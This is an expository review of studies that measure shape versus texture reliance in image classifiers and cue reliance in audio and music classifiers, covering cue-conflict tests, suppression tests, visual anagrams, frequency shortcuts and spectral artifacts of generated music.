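Babies see a blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured world, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks would rely more on shape if their training images changed in the same way. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into three curves, for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour.

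At each stage of training, the researchers blurred the images, weakened their colours and removed components whose contrast was too low to be seen at the simulated age. In one version, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life. They always tested the networks on sharp images.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The researchers compared it with three versions of the infant-vision training:

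- The version that gave priority to accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%.
- A balanced version had a shape bias of 83%, but its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.
- The version that gave priority to shape had a shape bias of 90%, within the range for people but below the 99% of Imagen.

The network gave fewer shape-based answers when the same levels of blur, contrast and colour came in random order. Contrast had the strongest effect. In a separate comparison, imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, while imitating only that of sharpness gave 41%. Imitating all three together gave 85%.

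The researchers chose the three versions after trying many settings and measuring each one's shape bias, so these scores show what the method can achieve when tuned for the test. Better evidence comes from IllusionBench, a different test in which the parts of a scene form a larger shape. The version that prioritised shape recognised 36.2% of these shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images recognised only 14.3%, although such training gives a high shape bias. A model that prefers shape in conflict pictures may therefore still fail to recognise an overall arrangement of parts.

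### Problems with the pictures

Kim and colleagues argue that style transfer does not separate the cues cleanly. They compared how well networks recognised each category's shape in conflict pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. The results for conflict pictures correlated with those for edge drawings but not silhouettes, which suggests that "shape" in the conflict pictures is mostly local contours. The results for texture also correlated with those for shape, as they would if the textures contained some shape. This is likely given the texture images used, since a picture of many clocks contains the shape of a clock many times.

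One cue can also hide the other. In a picture that combines the shape of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is unrecognisable. The constants α and β balance the two cues as measured by a CNN's activity, which may not match how visible each cue is to a person.

To measure this, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of conflict pictures. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

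This affects the human score as well as the networks'. If people often cannot identify a texture, they have little choice but to answer by shape. That may also help explain why people told to report the texture still mostly chose the shape.

### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A network that answers 8% of pictures by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that answers 80% by shape and 20% by texture.

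A model's shape bias can therefore rise when the model gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape. In *FlexiViT* (2022), vision transformers that divided the image into larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because they gave fewer texture answers. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in ResNets with less and less precision, shape bias also rose, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

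The restriction to 16 categories causes another problem. Suppose a network's first three guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog. Rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, so the test records "cat", the network's second guess. With all labels allowed, CNNs trained on ImageNet named the shape correctly in 4% of conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The restriction raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

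For many standard CNNs, restricting the labels to 16 changes the shape bias much less than the number of correct answers. VGG-16 had a shape bias of 10% with all labels and 11% with the restricted set, and AlexNet had 20% and 26%. People also had only 16 options, so restricting the networks makes sense when comparing the two. But it makes the networks appear to recognise the pictures much more often than they do.

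### Testing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of the categories, such as hourglass and iPod, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture.

For a shape image, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew its contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Each image contains only one of the two cues, so the cues don't conflict.

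People agreed much more often about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. But the tasks differed, because participants named one cue in each new image and two in each conflict image. CNNs also did better, recognising 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images with all labels allowed.

The new score uses the position of the correct label in a network's full ranking. If the correct label for image *i* is in position *r*ᵢ, the sensitivity to a cue over *N* images is

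(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ.

A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as ½ and a correct hundredth guess as 0.01. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. Reporting the two sensitivities separately shows whether a model is good or bad at both. The next table compares them with the shape bias from the old test, using the restricted set of labels.

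| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias in the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 (sees only 9 × 9 pixel patches) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 (a deeper version) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |
| CMT-B (a transformer that also uses convolutions) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

BagNet-9 is a useful check because it cannot detect overall shape, and its shape sensitivity is almost zero. ResNet-50 recognises isolated shapes and textures about equally well, although it classifies conflict pictures mostly by texture. Kim and colleagues found that the transformers they tested were more sensitive to shape than to texture, but they did not compare them directly with CNNs because the transformers had also been trained on more kinds of altered images.

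The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it. One ResNet-50 given heavy adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% in the old test, but its shape sensitivity in the new test was 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's 0.56. The training did not make the network better at recognising isolated contours. It may still have made the network favour shape over texture when both were present, but the new images cannot test this.

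Kim and colleagues also examined OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They tested three sizes of each, adding a simple ImageNet classifier to every model. On the old test, all three DINOv2 models but only one OpenCLIP model showed a statistically significant preference for shape. On the new test, all six did. In each family, models that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more sensitive to both cues.

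The clearer images show categories in which one cue dominates, so the results may not apply to categories that people recognise by a mixture of shape and texture. When the researchers used such categories, the effects of training methods meant to encourage shape were no longer statistically significant. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, so a model's measured shape preference depends on how well it recognises, for example, the outline of an hourglass compared with the surface of a strawberry.

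### Preference under competition

A conflict test measures a model's preference between two conflicting cues. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish this preference from reliance, which is how much a model needs each cue to recognise ordinary images.

A classifier can have a shape bias of zero without needing texture to classify accurately. When both cues predicted the class perfectly, the linear classifier from the section on theory followed texture in every conflict, so its shape bias was zero. Yet it would lose no accuracy without the texture feature, because the shape feature alone still gives cats a positive score and dogs a negative one.

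Real networks can also contain information about shape that does not decide their answers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of networks that preferred texture. The classifiers trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%.

The conflict experiments are therefore good evidence that many CNNs favour texture in these artificial pictures, and that training can change this. They don't show how much the same networks need texture in ordinary photographs, where both cues usually point to the same label. Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and reported that CNNs lost more accuracy when that cue was shape than when it was texture. Jiang and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

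## Removing, scrambling and filtering parts of the image

A suppression test weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy falls, so the network does not have to choose between two labels. However, few operations remove only one cue, and a network may misclassify the altered pictures, like silhouettes, simply because they are unlike its training images.

### Early tests

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Jo and Bengio deleted some of these frequencies from two collections of 32 × 32 pixel images, CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers). One filter deleted all frequencies above a limit, and the other deleted a randomly chosen tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every image. They adjusted both filters so that the objects still looked easy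 to recognise.

A 200-layer CNN trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs misclassified 5.2% of unaltered test images, 11.3% of randomly filtered ones and 23.4% of those with high frequencies removed. The largest gap in error between test sets was 28 percentage points, for a network trained on randomly filtered images and tested on images without high frequencies. A network trained on images without high frequencies misclassified only 7.1% of them, so they still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly. For images of house numbers, the gap after training on unaltered images was about 6 points, even though the filter removed about 94% of the frequencies, compared with about 63% for CIFAR-10.

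Training on all three kinds of image reduced the gaps on CIFAR-10 to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any abstraction, since it might only have learned to tolerate those filters. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can make a CNN depend on fine detail that the task does not require. That detail could be texture or the sharp edges of outlines, which the experiment cannot separate because both contain high frequencies.

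In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested outlines more directly by filling each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They showed the pictures to VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN. Its first answer matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four. Between those two labels alone, it gave the shape a higher probability for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals.

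The network did better with plain black silhouettes. Its top five answers included the right label for 20 of 40, so it must have used some information about contours. To find out what kind, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that the network had recognised, leaving most of the edges intact. The right label stayed in the top five for five of them, although its probability fell by more than half on average. People who saw each silhouette for one second named 97% of the intact ones but only 23% of the scrambled ones.

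The researchers also gave the six original silhouettes sawtooth edges, which changed the local contours but kept the overall shape. VGG-19 then failed to recognize them, while people had no difficulty. Six pictures and one network are a small sample, but both results suggest that VGG-19 used local contours much more than overall shape.

Another approach was to restrict the network instead of the image. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, score each small patch of an image separately for every category and then average the scores:

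score(category) = (1/*N*) Σₚ score(category, patch *p*).

The average does not depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet cannot use their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNets limited to patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels classify 41%, 55% and 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, but this does not prove that an ordinary network uses only small patches.

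### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested people and 12 networks on altered photographs. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To weaken global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To weaken local shape as well, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid.
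- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for as short a time as in the conflict test. They then chose a category from a grid of names or clicked "not clear". The researchers used names because the icons in the conflict test might have encouraged people to answer by shape.

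The main measure was relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 with standard training classified 95.4% of the originals correctly, so a relative accuracy of 80% means it classified about 76% of the altered photographs correctly.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
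| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Weakening local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than weakening texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled the network's relative accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid without changing its architecture.

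That improvement may come partly from training on altered photographs. The modern training procedure erases random rectangles from photographs and pastes pieces of one photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these changes resemble some of their tests.

They also suggest that CLIP resembled people so closely because it was trained with captions. However, DeiT, which was trained without captions, kept 73% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, so most of this resemblance does not require captions.

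The scoring rule put the networks at a disadvantage too. An answer counted only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%, while people could choose their best guess. When the researchers accepted each network's most probable answer, ConvNeXtV2's relative accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid rose from 65% to 75%, close to people's 76%. The standard ResNet-50's rose from 28% to 36%.

### Unequal amounts of shape and texture removed

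Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their alterations left in 800 photographs. For texture, they measured how much brightness varied within small windows and how much high-frequency energy remained. For shape, they compared the edges in each altered photograph with those at the same positions in the original.

The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. The experiment therefore compares removing about half of the texture with removing more than four-fifths of the shape.

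A rough correction is to divide each loss of accuracy by the amount of the cue removed. For the standard ResNet-50, this gives

texture: 0.205 / 0.479 ≈ 0.43, and

shape: 0.724 / 0.824 ≈ 0.88.

After the correction, the loss from weakening shape is about twice the loss from weakening texture, down from three and a half times. This assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line and that the two scales are comparable, and there is little reason to believe either. Stronger blurring doesn't solve the problem, because it also damages shape. A box blur, which averages all the pixels in a small square, reduced texture to 19% and shape to 36%.

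The shape measure also counts an edge as lost when it has only moved. The images were 224 pixels wide, so each tile in a 6 × 6 grid was about 37 pixels wide. A tile that shows a dog's eye still shows it after shuffling. Shuffling mainly destroys contours that cross tile borders, and "local shape" is an imprecise name for them.

The choice of photographs probably made the networks seem less dependent on each cue. The researchers mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and added others by hand when there were too few of these. Confidently classified photographs may contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still classify them correctly.

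Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% with texture weakened and 24% with local shape weakened. The 38% loss from weakening texture was nearly twice the 20% loss in the main experiment, although distinguishing 1,000 classes is also harder than distinguishing 16. Weakening local shape still reduced accuracy more in 88% of classes. Zebras, corn, stone walls and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

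Shuffling also creates straight lines where unrelated tiles meet. As a control, the researchers copied only these borders onto the unshuffled photographs. The table compares the relative accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50 on the shuffled photographs and on the unshuffled ones with borders added.

| Grid | Tile width | Standard training: shuffled | Standard training: borders only | Modern training: shuffled | Modern training: borders only |
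|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 112 pixels | 92% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 × 3 | 75 pixels | 83% | Not tested | 94% | Not tested |
| 4 × 4 | 56 pixels | 55% | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| 6 × 6 | 37 pixels | 28% | Not tested | 62% | Not tested |
| 8 × 8 | 28 pixels | 7% | 54% | 34% | 55% |

On the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, the two-pixel-wide borders alone caused between 40% and 50% of the standard network's loss, and about 80% and 70%, respectively, of the modern network's. Part of this effect is a real loss of shape, because the borders interrupt contours, but much of the damage may come from the added lines themselves.

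The 3 × 3 grid is also a weak test of global shape, since people kept 97% of their accuracy and so can easily recognise these photographs from nine separate pieces. A network that does well on the grid might still use global shape when it is available.

The paper's title therefore goes further than its evidence. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 can still recognise most of the photographs after they lose about half of their fine surface detail, by these measures. It doesn't show how much the network depends on the remaining half, or test which cue the network follows when texture and shape conflict.

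### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each of five medical and five satellite datasets, with the same simple changes to the training images. They compared these networks with networks for ordinary photographs, using relative accuracy corrected for chance.

Networks that classified ordinary photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Weakening texture had a moderate effect on networks that classified tissue and blood cells but little effect on those that classified retinas and skin lesions.

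Networks that classified satellite images depended on texture more than the other networks did, and also lost accuracy without colour. Fields and residential areas have distinctive surface patterns but no characteristic outline, so texture is often part of what their labels mean. All the networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come from the images and tasks.

Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite classifiers slightly more dependent on shape. In some cases, it reduced the damage from weakening texture or removing colour by up to 20%.

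### Squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that suppressing a cue never fully removes it, and criticizes the standard cue-conflict images for putting texture in the background as well as on the object. Kayyam prefers Baker and colleagues' design, in which texture appears only inside the object.

To compare the two methods, Kayyam trained small networks, ten times each, on 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels. Every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so shape or pattern alone was enough to classify the training images. The size and position of the objects varied randomly.

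The tests used four kinds of image:

- The original combinations of shape and texture
- Squares with dots and circles with stripes
- Texture covering the whole image, with no outline
- Shapes without a distinctive texture

The networks classified almost all the original combinations correctly. When the cues conflicted, they classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both showed a texture bias. In *Position*, Kayyam uses these experiments to argue that texture bias comes mainly from architecture.

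The experiment only weakly supports this claim. Besides CNNs, Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a fully connected network, which has no local filters. Texture alone worked better than shape alone for these networks too, so convolution can't be necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it.

The images also made texture the more available cue. If a square and a circle are both 14 pixels wide, the circle covers about 79% of the square, so they differ only at the corners, by about 42 pixels. Stripes and dots, however, can differ across the whole interior. When shape and texture both predict the label perfectly, the theory of availability therefore implies that networks should favour texture on these images, whether or not they use convolution.

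Kayyam also tested a sparse CNN, which suppresses all but the most active units. Sparsity made the network use shape more on the squares and circles with the same training data, so architecture can affect the preference. But sparsity did not improve results on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small images of digits and clothes.

Kayyam argues that changing the training data changes a CNN's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, so the bias returns on new kinds of data. Experiments on toy images can't show whether this is true of large networks and photographs. A better test would vary the architecture and the relative availability of the two cues separately, then check the trained networks on new data.

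### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues tested models' sensitivity to arrangement without removing any part of the image. They made each pair of pictures from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same textures and small pieces of contour, so a model needs information beyond the individual patches to recognise both animals.

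The researchers made these "visual anagrams" with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise, the model estimated the noise twice, once in the original arrangement with a prompt for a wolf and once in the shuffled arrangement with a prompt for an elephant. The researchers moved the second estimate back to the original arrangement and combined it with the first before the next step, so the patches gradually came to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

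The test has 72 pairs and nine animal categories. A model scores only when it recognises both pictures in a pair:

score = (number of pairs with both answers right) / (number of pairs).

Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. The rule makes middling performance look poor. A model that is right 41% of the time on each picture scores only about 17% if its two answers are independent.

| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
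|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (sees only 33 × 33 pixel patches) | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, a larger model also trained with text | 77.8% |

The best models came close to the human score. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 have similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, yet SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use arrangement. The two models also differ in their training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training with text.

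A model might solve the test by using the new edges where patches meet. BagNets provide some evidence against this, because they scored close to chance even though their small windows can cover these joins.

Doshi and colleagues tested more directly whether vision transformers use the arrangement of an image's parts, by restricting attention. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when each patch in its middle layers could use information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant patches. This suggests that DINOv2 recognises the anagrams by combining information from across the picture. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

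The pictures look like black paintings on a grey background, so a low score may partly reflect difficulty with the style. Still, across 86 networks, scores correlated with resistance to image noise (0.81) and with reliance on the foreground rather than the background (0.76). Shape bias correlated less strongly with both (0.62 and 0.32).

Adversarial training and training on stylised images raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. This agrees with the stylised network's poor result on IllusionBench.

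Doshi and colleagues also repeated the shape-texture conflict test with the background texture masked out. Measured shape bias, corrected for accuracy, rose consistently and substantially across the 86 networks. Where a network had both an ordinary version and one trained on stylised images, masking raised the ordinary version's score about as much as stylised training did. The networks themselves were unchanged, so part of the texture bias in the original test comes from the amount of texture in the pictures. This supports one of Burgert and colleagues' criticisms of the test.

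### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. To find such sets, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measured how much the network's loss increased. They kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and tested the network on images that contained only those.

A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of zebras after the images were filtered, but it also labelled 12% of the other filtered images "zebra". It also classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. These results suggest that the network relied more on stripes than on the animal's shape.

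Testing frequencies separately can miss combinations that work only together. It is also slow, and would take an estimated 8,500 hours for a ResNet-18 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a faster method that tests frequencies in groups:

1. Divide the range of frequencies into large blocks and choose 60% of them at random. Repeat this many times.
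2. For each class, keep the selections that give the network the lowest loss.
3. Divide those selections into smaller blocks and choose 60% again.
4. Continue for six stages.

Just under 5% of the frequencies remain, because 0.6⁶ is about 0.047. The search took about 220 hours. On the ten-class dataset, it found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the older method found them for two.

The new search found shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers trained on ImageNet. In the most extreme case, the class "window screen", ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs but 94% of filtered ones. A window screen is a fine mesh, and photographs of one often also show what is behind it, so removing most of the other information may have helped.

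Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found that most of these shortcuts correspond to texture. Networks generally did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs that preserved the texture. They did worse on the classes with shortcuts when tested on paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

A successful search shows that a few frequencies are enough for the network to recognise a class, but not that they are necessary, since it might recognise the class equally well from others. One of the transformers had strong shortcuts but also used other information in the full photographs.

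The filter may also make a network give the same label whatever the image shows. In the 2023 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on stylised images recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their selected frequencies, but it also gave that label to 55% of the other images. The 2025 search identified shortcuts only by how often the network recognised images from the class itself. For some of these shortcuts, the network could therefore be giving the same label to almost any image filtered in that way.

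### Pieces and their arrangement

Burgert and colleagues call the main local cue shape, while Kayyam calls it texture. The disagreement is partly about words, since a small piece of an animal can contain both fur and a contour. But Kayyam also argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments, which fits the results for VGG-19 on scrambled silhouettes and ResNet-50 on anagrams. In many networks trained on ImageNet, local pieces matter far more than their overall arrangement.

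These pieces can still be larger than a BagNet's patches. The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the tiles were 37 pixels wide, even though a BagNet can classify 61% of ImageNet photographs using patches 33 pixels wide. The added borders explain some of this loss, but ResNet-50 probably also uses contours longer than a tile and shorter than a whole object.

Training can greatly change how a network uses both the pieces of an image and their arrangement. With modern training, ResNet-50 became much better at recognising shuffled photographs. Among transformers of the same size, SigLIP was much better than the standard model at recognising anagrams. These two abilities are compatible. People can recognise many objects from separate pieces, and they use the arrangement when the pieces alone are ambiguous.

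## Sound and music classifiers tested by altering background and spectrum

Sounds in a recording add together, whereas a bird in a photograph hides the water behind it, so each pixel shows one or the other. When a dog barks in the rain, the bark and the rain both contribute energy to the same cells of the spectrogram, which makes isolating the bark much harder than cutting an object out of a picture. Adding a background to a clean recording is easy, however.

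The microphone and the room also affect every recording. In simplified form, its spectrum is

*X*(*f*, *t*) = *H*(*f*) × [*S*(*f*, *t*) + *B*(*f*, *t*)],

where *S* is the target sound, *B* is the background, and *H* describes how strongly the equipment and room pass each frequency *f*. Audio classifiers usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

log|*X*| = log|*H*(*f*)| + log|*S* + *B*|.

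Because *H* does not depend on the time *t*, a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes the upper rows of the spectrogram by the same amount throughout the recording. Compression formats can also affect the whole recording, for example by discarding the highest frequencies. Experimenters can therefore alter either the background events or the spectrum of the whole recording.

### Filters that change the genre

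*Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012) tested two classifiers by altering the spectrum of music. Both worked on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 30-second excerpts, 100 from each of ten genres. One system combined 2,500 one-question decision trees that used statistics of short stretches of sound, and it classified 78% of the GTZAN excerpts correctly. The other compared how quickly the energy in each frequency band fluctuated, and it classified 82% correctly.

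Sturm split recordings into 95 frequency bands, switched some off and added the rest back together. Both systems labelled "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western Swing song, as country. Changing the filter could make the first system label the song as any of the ten genres, and the second as any of eight. Some filters that left most bands on made the first system label it disco, pop, reggae or rock. The remaining labels apparently needed heavier filtering.

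In a second experiment, Sturm looked for sounds that the systems classified as typical of each genre. Short loops of drums, guitar and other instruments were combined at random, and Sturm kept combinations that a system assigned to a genre with very high confidence. Twenty people who had correctly named the genres of ten real excerpts then listened to 20 of these combinations. On average, they chose the same genre as the system for 1.85 of the 20, while guessing would give 2. One excerpt classified as reggae contained a loud banjo, and 90% of listeners called it country. The combinations were unlike real songs, so the results reveal little about accuracy on ordinary music, but they show that the systems could confidently assign a genre that people did not recognise in the excerpt.

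In the filtering experiment, Sturm judged by ear that the changes were too small to confuse a person. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) checked this assumption separately. Its filters reduced randomly chosen frequency bands by at most 20 decibels, which leaves at least a tenth of their amplitude. The task was to detect singing, so mild filtering, unlike adding or removing a voice, should not change the answer.

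Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, developed this approach into a general test named after Clever Hans. An experimenter filters the recordings that a system labels correctly, keeps the versions that now receive a wrong label, and repeats this with new filters. If filters that don't matter to listeners can reduce the score to chance, the original score probably depended on something other than the music. Sturm concluded that three leading systems had excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

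This conclusion is stronger than the filtering evidence supports. The search keeps only the failures, so it doesn't show what a typical filter would do. A system could also use rhythm or harmony and still make mistakes when the balance of frequencies changes. The test does show that these systems don't meet the first requirement for concept use, because their answers change even though the music stays the same.

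### Repeated artists and inaudible frequencies

*The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) also catalogues faults in GTZAN that could raise scores without any filtering. Some recordings appear more than once, and some artists have several excerpts. The reggae excerpts include at least three by Bob Marley, so a system that recognises his voice can classify those correctly without having learned to identify reggae in general.

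Researchers call this the artist effect. The related album effect arises because songs on the same album often share musicians, studio equipment and mastering, the final adjustment of volume and frequency balance. A random split can put songs from the same album in both the training and test sets.

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, compared two ways of dividing GTZAN. The first was a random split, with 75% of each genre for training. For the second, they removed 70 repeated or distorted recordings and split the rest into 640 for training and 290 for testing, with no artist in both sets. The systems scored lower on the second split, though the drop was smaller than in earlier re-evaluations. Part of the drop may come from training on 640 recordings instead of 750. The comparison also cannot separate the effect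 of an artist's voice and style from that of the recording equipment.

The researchers then looked for the information the systems used. These systems passed each recording through filters and measured the energy in each band, and some also measured how that energy fluctuated. In the simplest version, 12 of the 85 filters were centred below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing.

To find out whether these inaudible bands mattered, the researchers trained a decision tree, instead of the original classifier, on different groups of measurements. This showed which frequencies helped predict the labels. When they then weakened the frequencies below 20 Hz in the test recordings, the original type of classifier reproduced fewer of GTZAN's labels.

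Energy below 20 Hz could come from recording equipment or be a by-product of the music, such as heavy drumming. In either case, listeners cannot hear it, so they do not need it to recognise a genre. This experiment is more informative than a search for any filter that causes mistakes, because it identifies a particular cue and shows that the system's score depends on it.

### New recording devices

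A sound-scene classifier identifies the kind of place where someone made a recording, such as a park. Differences between recording devices have long been a problem for these classifiers. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that gives entrants the identity of the device used for each test recording, so they can build specialised models for known devices. But some test devices do not appear in the training data.

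*Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) tests this problem on 64 hours of recordings from ten kinds of scene. The researchers train the initial classifier only on recordings from device A, then test it on device A and five other devices. The dataset's creators simulated three of the five by applying filters measured from real devices to recordings from device A. This changes *H* while keeping the scene the same, but it misses other differences between devices, such as a device's own noise.

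A failure on these recordings would not mean that the classifier had used the device to guess the scene, because device A recorded every kind of scene in the training data and its spectral mark did not predict any label. The classifier may have learned that traffic has a certain amount of low-frequency energy. This is useful information, but a new microphone changes the measured amount.

Subtracting each frequency's average over time would remove a constant *H*, but it would also remove the scene's average spectrum, which may be the best evidence for a steady sound such as distant traffic. One recording is not enough to determine how much of the average comes from the place and how much from the microphone.

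### Spectral signs of machine-generated music

Detectors of machine-generated music also rely on the spectrum, but there it can contain real evidence of how the sound was made. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, first ruled out some spurious cues. If most of the human-made tracks were classical and most of the generated ones pop, a detector could score well by recognising classical music. To avoid this, they passed each of 25,000 human-made tracks through nine versions of the components that music generators use to compress and reconstruct sound. The copies kept the original music and file bitrate.

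A CNN distinguished the originals from the copies with 99.8% accuracy. It also detected 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete music generator whose output was not in its training data.

With Akesbi, the same researchers explained what a detector can use in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Many generators produce sound through several layers that each increase the number of values per second. Such a layer first inserts zeros between the existing values. If it doubles the rate, the constant signal 1, 1, 1 becomes

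1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals a constant ½ plus a pattern that alternates between +½ and −½. The alternating pattern is a tone at the highest frequency the new signal can carry. More generally, inserting zeros copies the peak at zero frequency to regularly spaced higher frequencies. The layer then applies a short learned filter, which usually weakens these peaks without removing them all.

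Encodec, a component of several generators, has four such layers, which multiply the rate by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. The 48,000 Hz version starts with 150 values per second, so the theory predicts 161 peaks, one at every multiple of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz. The researchers trained another component, DAC, on three music collections, and twice on one of them with different random seeds. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies each time, so their positions depended on the architecture, not on the training music or the learned weights.

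*MUSEBENCH* (2026) made similar peaks easier to see by applying a Fourier transform to the spectrum itself, which reveals their regular spacing.

A simple linear detector based on these peaks was more than 99% accurate in several tests, but it detected only 39.8% of tracks from a version of the generator Udio that was absent from its training data. The researchers suspect that this version had a different architecture. A much larger detector reportedly recognised 96% of that version's tracks, although it had trained on different human-made music. Generated music may therefore contain signs other than these peaks.

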